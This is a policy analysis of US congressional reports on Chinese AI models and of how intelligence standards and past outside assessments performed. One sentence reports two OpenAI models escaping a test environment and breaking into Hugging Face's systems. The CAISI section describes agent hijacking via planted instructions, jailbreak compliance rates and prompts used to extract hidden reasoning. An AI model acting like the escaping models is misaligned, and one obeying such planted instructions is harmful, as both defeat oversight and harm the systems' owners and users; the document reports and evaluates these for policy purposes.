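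The proposed ban would cover federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process. Under other recommendations, the government would systematically test Chinese models, share threat information and penalize developers that extract abilities from American models without permission.

The ban would apparently not affect Airbnb's customer service or DoorDash's ordinary operations. The Commission's plan might affect private companies more, because it covers uses of sensitive personal data. Both plans are close to the middle course that Remler (2026) recommended in August in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which argued against banning Chinese models and against ignoring their risks.

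### Compared with 2024 and 2025

The joint report has better evidence than the two best-known earlier reports. The Commission offered no evidence in 2024 that China was racing to build AGI, and the Select Committee relied in 2025 mainly on news stories and other published work about DeepSeek. In 2026 the two House committees had records from companies that used the models and the federal advisory on distillation.

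These records partly provided the "granular understanding of real-world deployment" that *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) had urged policymakers to act on. The committees also included facts that weakened their own case. They acknowledged that running a model on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China, and they reported how easily DoorDash could switch.

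The strongest wording is in the parts that most people will read, as it was with DeepSeek in 2025. The chairmen were less careful in the foreword, where they wrote that Beijing was using "stolen intelligence" to catch up and that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". In the title of its press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted".

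The classified annex makes the report harder to judge. Two public annexes cover Zhipu's military links and state support for Chinese developers, but only readers with clearances can see the third. It might contain proof that Beijing directed the distribution of open weights, tests showing a lag of less than five months, or doubts that the public text leaves out. Outsiders cannot tell which findings depend on it, so they can criticize the public evidence but cannot show that a finding is wrong.

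Democrats do not appear to have joined the new report. The two Republican chairmen released it and wrote its foreword, and news coverage names no Democratic co-author. In 2025, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee released the DeepSeek report with Moolenaar, and SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025) called that report bipartisan. Democrats may agree with much of the new report, but they have not publicly vouched for its evidence in the same way.

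### Responses

Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*), so their position is known mainly from what they told the committees. Bot Mutiny found no allegation in the pages it read that any of the companies had broken the law.

Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, praised the report for explaining the danger of leaving the market for cheap open models to China. He told Smalley that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money. That claim is too broad for these three companies, since they had internal evaluation records to hand over and Airbnb kept its models on American servers.

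Open-source developers had argued for Chinese models before the report came out. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs one of the largest repositories of AI models. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, to help investigate and contain the breach, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). The committees' warning concerns a newer Zhipu model, but the episode shows that defenders also use such models and would lose them under a broad ban.

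Chinese officials do not seem to have replied publicly to either November report, though state media had attacked the inquiry in August. In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese industry experts called the request political and warned that such actions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the committees' second finding supports their point about cost.

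Beijing also has reasons not to engage with the Commission. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology quoted by 观察者网, said Beijing sees it as a participant in policymaking rather than a neutral fact-finder. In his view, Chinese officials see risk and little benefit in letting technology executives speak frankly to commissioners.

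## How have the claims held up?

Evidence that emerged after spring 2025 supports the claims that DeepSeek distilled American models and that its models censor answers and are easy to misuse. The evidence is mixed on whether China is racing to AGI and whether DeepSeek used restricted chips. It contradicts the claim that the American lead is only about three months.

Whether a claim proved true is separate from how well it was supported when made. A committee that makes a claim without evidence may be right by luck, and that should not lead Congress to trust its next report more.

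### Is China racing to AGI?

When Jacob Helberg said in November 2024 that China was racing to develop AGI, the Commission had published no evidence for the claim. Whether it is true depends partly on which people in China it refers to. ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* asks separately whether policymakers are committed to AGI, whether the leading laboratories think it is near, and whether investors are funding it.

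The companies have been fairly open about their aims. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

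The government's aims are harder to determine. The Jamestown Foundation's autumn 2025 analysis, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that the state wants AGI too. Its best evidence comes from local governments. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute to build agents with the core mental abilities of humans. In 2023 the city published measures that included "exploring new paths toward AGI". Anhui Province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai announced its own AGI program in April 2025.

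The Jamestown Foundation relied more on interpretation for its claim about the national government. It argued that the State Council had made AGI a national goal in its "AI+" plan of August 2025, but the passages it quoted concern AI agents, scientific models and "AI-native enterprises", and none mentions AGI.

The clearest national statement came in March 2026, when the government wrote in its 15th Five-Year Plan that China would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The consultancy Trivium China, in *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, called this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium read "explore" as a hedge, perhaps because Beijing doubted that ever larger models were the only route, or did not want to tie its strategy to a disputed idea. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*,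 a newsletter analysis, also concluded that Beijing was still more interested in near-term uses.

The translation is also disputed. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the subject took up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. A commenter replied that the Chinese term had appeared in AI plans since 2017 and was better translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". On that reading, Beijing may want AI that can do many jobs without expecting it to outperform people at all of them. The Commission's own researchers drew a similar distinction in their March working paper.

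Several observers found little urgency about AGI in Beijing. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) described the Five-Year Plan's tone on AI as "remarkably subdued". In September, VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) said that Chinese officials were intent on wide domestic use of AI that they could monitor and steer.

Chinese companies are also spending much less on AI than American ones. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told the Select Committee that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, roughly nine times as much per company each year. Export controls and a shortage of capital hold Chinese developers back, so their lower spending does not prove that they are less ambitious. But the one "Manhattan Project-like program"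 that Chan identified in China is meant to make the country largely self-sufficient in chips.

The Jamestown Foundation would reply that wide use of AI and the pursuit of AGI are parts of the same strategy. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* similarly argues that exposing AI to real-world problems in that city helps China progress toward general AI. Both analyses may well be right about how Chinese planners think. But if putting AI into factories counts as racing to AGI, so does almost any AI policy. A race in the Commission's sense would need something more specific, such as a national AGI program with its own budget and deadline, and neither analysis describes one.

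Chinese Communist Party thinkers are at least taking the subject seriously. On 16 November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion", though it did not call for slowing down.

The claims have partly held up. Leading Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, while the government seems to be exploring it as one aim among many. Helberg supported his claim poorly. Commissioners could have cited better evidence, such as the Beijing institute, the city's measures and Anhui's plan, which all predate the Commission's 2024 report.

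### Did DeepSeek distill American models?

In April 2025 the main evidence was a letter from OpenAI. In February 2026 three American developers disclosed more:

- OpenAI said that most of the unauthorized distillation it had seen appeared to come from China, and that DeepSeek had hidden the source of its requests behind "obfuscated third-party routers".
- Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fox News was the first to obtain its report. The counts are totals for the three companies, so DeepSeek's own share was smaller.
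- Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to extract its Gemini model's reasoning. It said that such attacks did not come only from China.

The White House made the accusation official on 23 April. A memo by Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, refers to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. That figure is similar to Anthropic's count, so the memo may partly repeat what companies had already disclosed.

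The NSA, CISA and the FBI published the most detailed government account on 8 September 2026. They wrote that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarizes their findings on each company:

- DeepSeek ran an organized campaign from late 2024 that fed the training of V3 and R1. It targeted Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models.
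- Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.
- Alibaba distilled Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen's customer service, which is the job Airbnb uses Qwen for.
- MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.
- StepFun spread its requests across pools of employee accounts.
- Zhipu, under its newer name Z.AI, extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop step-by-step reasoning.

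DeepSeek's reported method fits OpenAI's earlier complaint about "reasoning outputs". American developers usually hide much of the reasoning their models produce before answering. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies described prompts used to make a model imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. A weaker model trained on such text can learn how to approach a problem as well as what the answer is.

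The advisory is weaker evidence about the original R1, the subject of the Select Committee's finding. Most of the American models that the agencies listed as DeepSeek's targets, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, were released after R1, which came out in January 2025. Only some of the GPT-4 models are old enough to have helped train it. DeepSeek also reused the names R1 and V3 for updated versions later in 2025, and the agencies may have been referring partly to those.

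DeepSeek gave its own account in a paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025. The company said it taught the model to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training process rewards correct ones. It denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Other developers have since built reasoning models with similar methods, so DeepSeek could have produced R1 without copying another model's reasoning. But the paper does not explain the account activity OpenAI reported.

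Fraudulent accounts alone do not prove distillation. Lawfare describes a supply chain that sells access to American models to ordinary Chinese customers, who cannot get it legitimately. Sellers provide foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents, and sometimes recruit people in low-income countries to pass verification in person. The agencies therefore also relied on other signs, such as accounts that sent thousands or millions of queries on a single topic.

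It is still unclear how much distillation contributed to Chinese models. The agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, in a passage CyberScoop quoted. Chan had told the Select Committee in April that distillation could improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories were also making genuine innovations. The agencies were better placed than Chan to see the extraction, but not to measure how much it helped. China's embassy denied the accusations. Its spokesman, Liu Chang, called them an intentional attack on the country's progress in AI, The Next Web reported.

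The claim that DeepSeek distilled American models is supported, though how much distillation contributed to the original R1 is still unknown. In April 2025, the Select Committee had reasonable grounds to call distillation likely, because OpenAI could see its own account records, but it did not have grounds to state it as fact.

### Did DeepSeek use restricted chips?

The Select Committee's 2025 evidence was an outside estimate of DeepSeek's chips that included 10,000 H100s, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China without a license. In June 2025 an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around export controls. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

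The House Select Committee on China's April 2026 report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, collects later news reports about Blackwell chips, a newer and more powerful generation that Nvidia may not sell to China. In December 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on "several thousand" Blackwells. In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official confirmed to Reuters that DeepSeek was using the chips. The official said they were "likely clustered" at a data center in Inner Mongolia and that DeepSeek would probably remove technical signs of their use. In April, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was hiring engineers for that site.

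If the chips are in Inner Mongolia, the remote-access loophole does not explain how they got there. ByteDance, by contrast, was reportedly using about 36,000 Blackwell chips through a cloud company in Malaysia, which American rules did not forbid at the time. The official who described the Inner Mongolia site was anonymous and has published no records or photographs, so outsiders cannot check the statement.

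Prosecutors have shown that smuggling is common enough to make the accusation plausible. In December 2025 the US government announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, which warehouse workers had relabeled under an invented brand and declared as "adapters". In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. Courts have yet to decide most of these cases, and the committee's summaries do not name DeepSeek as a buyer in any of them.

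In 2025 the committee wrote that Singapore had charged three people over illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Its 2026 account of the arrests described servers going to China through a shell company and did not mention DeepSeek. Yet the committee also wrote in 2026 that its earlier investigation had "revealed" that DeepSeek's models benefited from restricted chips, although the 2025 evidence did not establish this.

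DeepSeek wrote in its *Nature* paper that it had trained R1 on 512 H800s. Nvidia could sell that chip in China until October 2023, so by this account DeepSeek did not need smuggled chips for R1. DeepSeek had a reason not to admit using smuggled chips, but 512 chips would have been a small part of the stock SemiAnalysis attributed to it.

The meaning of "restricted" has also changed. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licenses for sales of the H200, which is more powerful than the H100, and Beijing approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. A company could therefore have broken the law in 2024 to get a chip weaker than the ones its competitors could buy with a license in 2026.

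For DeepSeek's later models, an official and several news organizations support the committee's claim that the company used illegally obtained chips, but there is no public proof that it trained R1 on such chips. The claim was weak when made because the committee had an estimate of the chips DeepSeek could use but little evidence of how DeepSeek got them.

### Are the models censored and insecure?

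The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the most systematic test on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

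One of the two kinds of attack in CAISI's security tests was agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material, such as an email or web page, that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow the planted instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' passwords.

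Jailbreaking means wording a request so that the model ignores its safety training. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. These figures are more informative than "12 times", which could mean 12 percent compared with 1 percent, or 60 percent compared with 5.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. This is better evidence than the Select Committee's 85 percent figure because CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones, which Promptfoo had not yet done when it produced that figure. It does not confirm the 85 percent, though, because Promptfoo counted refusals rather than misleading content.

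CAISI is not neutral. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". President Trump's AI plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models and look for malign influence. Its choice of American models may also have widened the security gap. Only gpt-oss was open-weight, and the companies that run the others on their own servers can add filters around them. But bias or filters alone are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 94 to 8.

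Repetition can make the evidence look broader than it is. In June 2026 CNAS wrote that DeepSeek-based agents were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than their American counterparts. CAISI had reported the same number nine months earlier, for one model that DeepSeek had since replaced. CNAS also reported that Chinese models were becoming more ideologically aligned with the Communist Party with every new model.

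The joint advisory of September 2026 adds little here because it covers distillation, not censorship or security flaws. But distillation may be one cause of weak safeguards. Anthropic argued in February that models built through large-scale distillation were unlikely to keep the original's safety protections. Kratsios made a similar point in April about guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Distillation does not explain the political censorship, which Chinese law requires.

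The evidence supports both parts of the claim, on censorship and on security. The Select Committee had good evidence of censorship when it made the claim, though not for the 85 percent figure. Its evidence on security was mainly about DeepSeek's app, but CAISI later found serious weaknesses in the models themselves. CAISI did not test whether the app sent data to China Mobile, so that allegation remains unproven.

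### Is the American lead only three months?

An unnamed executive gave this figure in the Select Committee's 2025 report. Two later measurements put the usual lead at more than twice that. In a study that Mahmood cited to the committee, Epoch AI estimated on 2 January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. CAISI (2026) reported on 1 May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind.

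CAISI's method treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model has a one-half chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It then converted ability to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task.

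V4 Pro scored about 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1260. That gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times as high, so it should solve over 90 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI expressed the lag in months by finding an American model of similar ability to V4 Pro, which was GPT-5, released by OpenAI about eight months before.

The size of the lead depends heavily on the task:

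| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

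In mathematics, V4 Pro did better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only about two months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a lag of about two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which protects against picking tests that favor American models.

Two of the tests with the widest gaps, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, used tasks that were not public. Developers can inflate their models' scores by training on public questions, deliberately or by accident. But PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 also measure different skills from the mathematics and science tests, so the wider gaps do not necessarily mean that DeepSeek trained on the public tests. A test also can no longer distinguish between models once they all score close to 100 percent.

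The eight-month estimate also depends on CAISI's weighting. CAISI gave five subjects equal weight, although hacking and abstract reasoning had only one test each in the V4 Pro evaluation and mathematics had three. A buyer who mainly wanted help with mathematics or routine programming could reasonably think the Chinese model was less than eight months behind.

American models of this level had lost their price advantage. In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best at similar performance. By the following spring, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven tests.

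Unreleased models complicate the measurement further. CAISI compared publicly released models. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in June, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equal one in September. The lag is three months by release date but eight by completion date. If the Chinese company had also finished its model before September and held it back, the lag by completion date would be shorter than eight months.

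This is a practical problem because developers do withhold models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee measured Zhipu's hacking ability against one such model, Mythos Preview. A comparison of public models would have excluded it and made China look closer to the lead. Comparisons of public models are still right for a company choosing a product, but officials who want to know what each country's laboratories can do need estimates that include unreleased models, and those estimates are much harder to check.

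Later measurements contradict the claim that the overall lead was three months, although the gap may be that small or smaller on some tasks. The claim had little support when it was made, because it came from one anonymous executive who did not say what was being compared. It was still closer to the later measurements than the 18-month figure it was meant to correct.

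## Do analytic standards make assessments more accurate?

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the accuracy of US intelligence reports that follow Directive 203 and those that don't. Research on related questions suggests that the standards help readers check an analyst's reasoning, but there is much less evidence that they make the conclusions more accurate.

The October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons was wrong even though the agencies had coordinated it and printed a dissent in it. These steps make an estimate look trustworthy without guaranteeing that it is correct. The mistaken estimate doesn't count against Directive 203, because it came before the directive and helped bring about the standards.

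### Do reviewers agree on what good analysis is?

A rule such as "argue clearly" is of little use if two reviewers of the same report disagree about whether it was followed. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues had 15 people grade 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems. The raters used ODNI's rating scale, which runs from poor to excellent for most of the tradecraft rules. They had postgraduate training in the humanities and experience marking essays, and they practiced together for two hours first.

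The researchers measured agreement from 0 to 1, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the raters. For a single rater it was 0.37, which counts as poor. Averaging three raters' scores raised it to 0.61, just inside the good range, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90. With three raters, dropping the rule about charts and maps raised agreement almost as much as doubling the number of raters.

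This is fairly reassuring about ODNI, whose procedure calls for two raters to agree on an evaluation and a third to check it. Professional reviewers might also be more consistent than the raters in the study, though real intelligence problems are harder to grade than invented ones. A congressional body that gave a checklist to a single staff member would have less reason to trust the ratings.

Tim van Gelder, whose research group ran the study, has criticized the scale. Raters told the group that it encouraged box-ticking, since a report could earn points just for having a section on assumptions, however weak. Some rules overlap, because arguing well usually includes weighing alternatives. If reviewers simply add up the points, a report with terrible logic can score well by doing everything else properly. Van Gelder also reported, however, that scores on the scale broadly matched the verdicts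 of his group's own experts.

His strongest point is that even the rule on accuracy mostly measures clarity. Raters label a judgement "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned" instead of giving it a number, and these labels describe how the analyst worded it. A reviewer grading a new forecast cannot know whether it will come true.

### How often are intelligence forecasts right?

The most encouraging evidence comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts had made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011 (*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*). The analysts had assigned numerical probabilities in internal drafts, and outside experts later coded what had happened. In 94 percent of cases, the analysts had given a probability above 50 percent to an event that happened or below 50 percent to one that didn't.

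A perfectly calibrated analyst's 75 percent forecasts come true 75 percent of the time. The Canadians were off by about 13 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too cautious. When Mandel and Barnes made the forecasts bolder, for example by changing 75 percent to 90, the average error fell below 5 points. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), they found the same mixture of skill and caution in 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely", which suggests that analysts can use likelihood terms well.

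Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the first Canadian study. Many of its questions may have been easy, because almost all the forecasts covered less than a year and over half earned perfect or nearly perfect scores. They also pointed out that the usual scoring method treats all mistakes alike, so an analyst whose only mistake was missing World War III would have an excellent score. The same problem applies to warnings about AGI, because a good record on routine questions is weak evidence that someone can foresee a rare and enormous change.

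The Canadian studies do not test Directive 203 either, since it does not apply in Canada and the studies had no comparison group working without standards. Mandel and Barnes thought accountability might explain the results, because the analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and other skeptical readers.

American reports did worse in a study more directly relevant to the directive. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) examined 99 forecasts from 41 reports that several US agencies produced together between 2012 and 2014, when the first version of the directive was in force. The reports expressed uncertainty in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. Stastny and Lehner compared these estimates with the prices on an internal prediction market, where intelligence staff bet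 points on future events.

The reports missed the outcome by an average of 42 percentage points, while the market missed by 30. Of the 24 events to which the reports seemed to give a 60 to 80 percent chance, only eight happened. The readers also disagreed about what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two people answered, their estimates differed by at least 50 points.

The readers may have caused some of this error, since their own opinions slightly influenced their interpretations. The researchers also turned loosely worded passages into precise questions that the reports had not quite answered. But members of Congress have to interpret loose wording too, and if experienced analysts cannot agree on what a passage implies, lawmakers are unlikely to do better.

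National security officials are much less careful when they judge alone. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman analyzed more than 60,000 judgements by officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements that the officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only about 60 percent of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

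The Canadians were more cautious, which suggests that review by managers and colleagues helps, although the two groups answered different kinds of questions. Many commissioners are former national security officials, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be better calibrated than the people Friedman surveyed.

### Do structured techniques help?

Directive 203 requires analysts to weigh alternatives, and many intelligence organizations teach set methods for doing so. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, designed by CIA veteran Richards Heuer. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, marks which evidence conflicts with which explanation, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. For DeepSeek's R1, the explanations might be distillation, smuggled chips and good engineering.

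Heuer wanted his method to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes. One weakness of the method is that an explanation can win simply because nobody has much evidence about it. It has also done poorly in trials. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 50 analysts judged four hypotheses using 12 items of evidence. The half who had learned the technique were no more accurate than the others, and their reasoning was less consistent. In a trial with 191 law students, the technique did not change how likely they thought a suspect was to be guilty.

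Dhami and colleagues then tested the table itself on 161 university students and staff. Heuer's layout did not reduce confirmation bias, but a version that listed the explanations down the side did. In their second study, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts did not show the bias. The technique may therefore address a bias that many analysts do not have.

These short, artificial exercises tested one way of weighing alternatives, not the practice in general. They do show why untested methods are a poor basis for trust. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argues that the profession's norms grew out of the views of respected insiders, with little testing, and suggests that some current practices may make analysis worse.

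### Showing one's reasoning and being right

The standards mainly ensure the first of these. An analyst can describe every source honestly, consider the alternatives and still be wrong because a source lied or the decisive fact was unavailable. In 2024, analysts would not have learned what China's leaders privately thought about AGI by following the standards more closely.

Visible reasoning is still useful because it lets readers question weak evidence and helps investigators later find the step that went wrong. An estimate written under the standards therefore deserves more trust only in the sense that readers can better judge how far to rely on it.

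To find out whether analysts are usually right, someone has to record their forecasts and later count how many came true. Mandel and Barnes noted that intelligence organizations seldom do this. Clear wording makes such a count possible, but even in the Canadian unit, about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers attached were too vague for the outside experts to say definitely whether they had come true.

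### The dismissals of 2025

Standards also depend on managers who will accept unwelcome conclusions. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, fired the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims* (2025) reports that the firings came weeks after the council contradicted Trump's claim that Venezuela's leader was overseeing an "invasion" by the gang Tren de Aragua. The council found no coordination between the gang and the Venezuelan government. The administration had relied on that alleged link to deport Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law.

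Gabbard's office said she was working with Trump to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. It said the two officials were fired because they opposed Trump, but it gave no examples, according to the Florida radio station WOKV. The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials* reported that she also moved the council from its offices at the CIA into her own organization.

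Critics thought the firings were themselves political, though Gabbard said she was fighting politicization. The Week's *Gabbard fires intelligence chiefs after Venezuela report* quoted a description of them as "the latest purge". Both officials had more than 25 years of experience, and a CNN report carried by the California television station KION quoted praise of Collins as "a real China expert".

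The administration is right in principle that a director should act if senior officials are slanting analysis against a president, because Directive 203 requires analysis to be independent of politics. But Gabbard's office identified no slanted passage or broken rule, and the timing supports the critics. Whatever the motive, other analysts could reasonably conclude that an unwelcome finding might end their careers. If they softened their judgements as a result, the rating scale would not show it, because they could still describe the sources, weigh the alternatives and choose a proper likelihood term.

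### Could Congress adopt the standards?

Congress could apply parts of the directive to the Commission and the Select Committee. The parts vary considerably in cost, and most do not appear to have a prominent sponsor.

The easiest improvement would be better source notes. The notes in the DeepSeek report show where a claim came from but not how reliable the source was. The report could have added a sentence saying that OpenAI competes with DeepSeek. The main objection is that companies and witnesses may be less willing to help if a report discusses their motives, and the Commission depends on people who testify voluntarily.

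Likelihood terms would be harder to introduce. Members who want a unanimous report might settle on whichever term nobody objects to, and Friedman's results suggest that untrained officials would often choose a term that is too strong. The terms would help most if staff later checked the forecasts and published the results. Stastny and Lehner suggested combining prediction markets to estimate what will happen with written analysis to explain why. The Commission could try this by asking a panel of forecasters to assess a few of its checkable claims before publication.

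Members could also record dissents beside particular claims, as intelligence agencies do in their estimates. A commissioner who supported the 2024 report but doubted its AGI recommendation could have said so in a sentence. But dissents in Congress might follow party lines, and commissioners may feel that unanimity gives their recommendations more weight.

Congress could also ask the intelligence agencies for a written response to each report's main factual claims. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, already routinely prints agencies' comments in its reports. The intelligence agencies would object that confirming or denying a claim can expose a source. Given the 2025 dismissals, readers would also have reason to wonder whether a response reflected the evidence or the White House's wishes.

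The most ambitious idea is a permanent office that compares countries' technological strength, and it has sponsors. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary federal body, proposed a Technology Competition Council in the White House in 2021. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the think tank that Mike Kuiken advises, took up the proposal and suggested that the council or a new Office for Global Competition Analysis regularly compare American and rival technologies. Senators Michael Bennet, Todd Young and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create such an office in 2023.

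SCSP's *Welcome to the Arena* (2025) was partly a trial run of the council's work. SCSP had high confidence that China was ahead in advanced batteries, citing its capacity to make 1,705 gigawatt-hours a year, compared with 93 in the United States. It had low confidence in its judgement that the trend was "contested". Few congressional reports distinguish so clearly between a country's current position and the trend.

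The trial does not show that the office would work as well inside government. SCSP could publish whatever it concluded, but a White House office would answer to the president, and its comparisons might make the president's technology policies look bad. Congress could avoid this conflict by setting up the office in the legislative branch, but the office would then need its own access to secret intelligence and to American companies' unreleased models.

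## How did earlier outside assessments turn out?

Most of the warnings about Chinese AI are too recent to check against events. But outsiders have challenged official views of foreign threats since the 1950s, and archives and later events have settled many of the older disputes. In five well-known cases, the outsiders often found a real weakness in the official view but tended to overstate how large or imminent the danger was.

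### The Gaither report and the missile gap

In 1957 the National Security Council asked for an outside study of how to protect Americans from nuclear attack. More than 90 people took part, many of them scientists and engineers who knew military technology. The first director was H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had led the Ford Foundation. The panel could question officials across the government, and some members saw especially sensitive intelligence. It delivered its secret report on 7 November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The report is now public in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976).

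The panel thought the Soviets had "probably surpassed us" in developing intercontinental ballistic missiles. It wrote in the main text that they "may" be able to attack with these missiles by 1959, but in an appendix that they "will probably" have a significant force by then. It feared that a surprise nuclear missile attack could destroy most American bombers on the ground. It proposed about $44 billion in extra spending over five years, at a time when the defense budget was $38 billion a year. More than half would have gone to fallout shelters and other protection for civilians.

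The outsiders had taken their estimates of Soviet strength from the agencies, so they were not correcting them here. A month later the CIA (1957) and its partners predicted that the Soviets would probably have up to 10 prototype ICBMs by mid-1959. They thought the Soviets could have 100 about a year after reaching that point, and 500 within two or at most three years of it. The agencies had evidence of only four launches from the new Soviet test range, two of which had put satellites into orbit.

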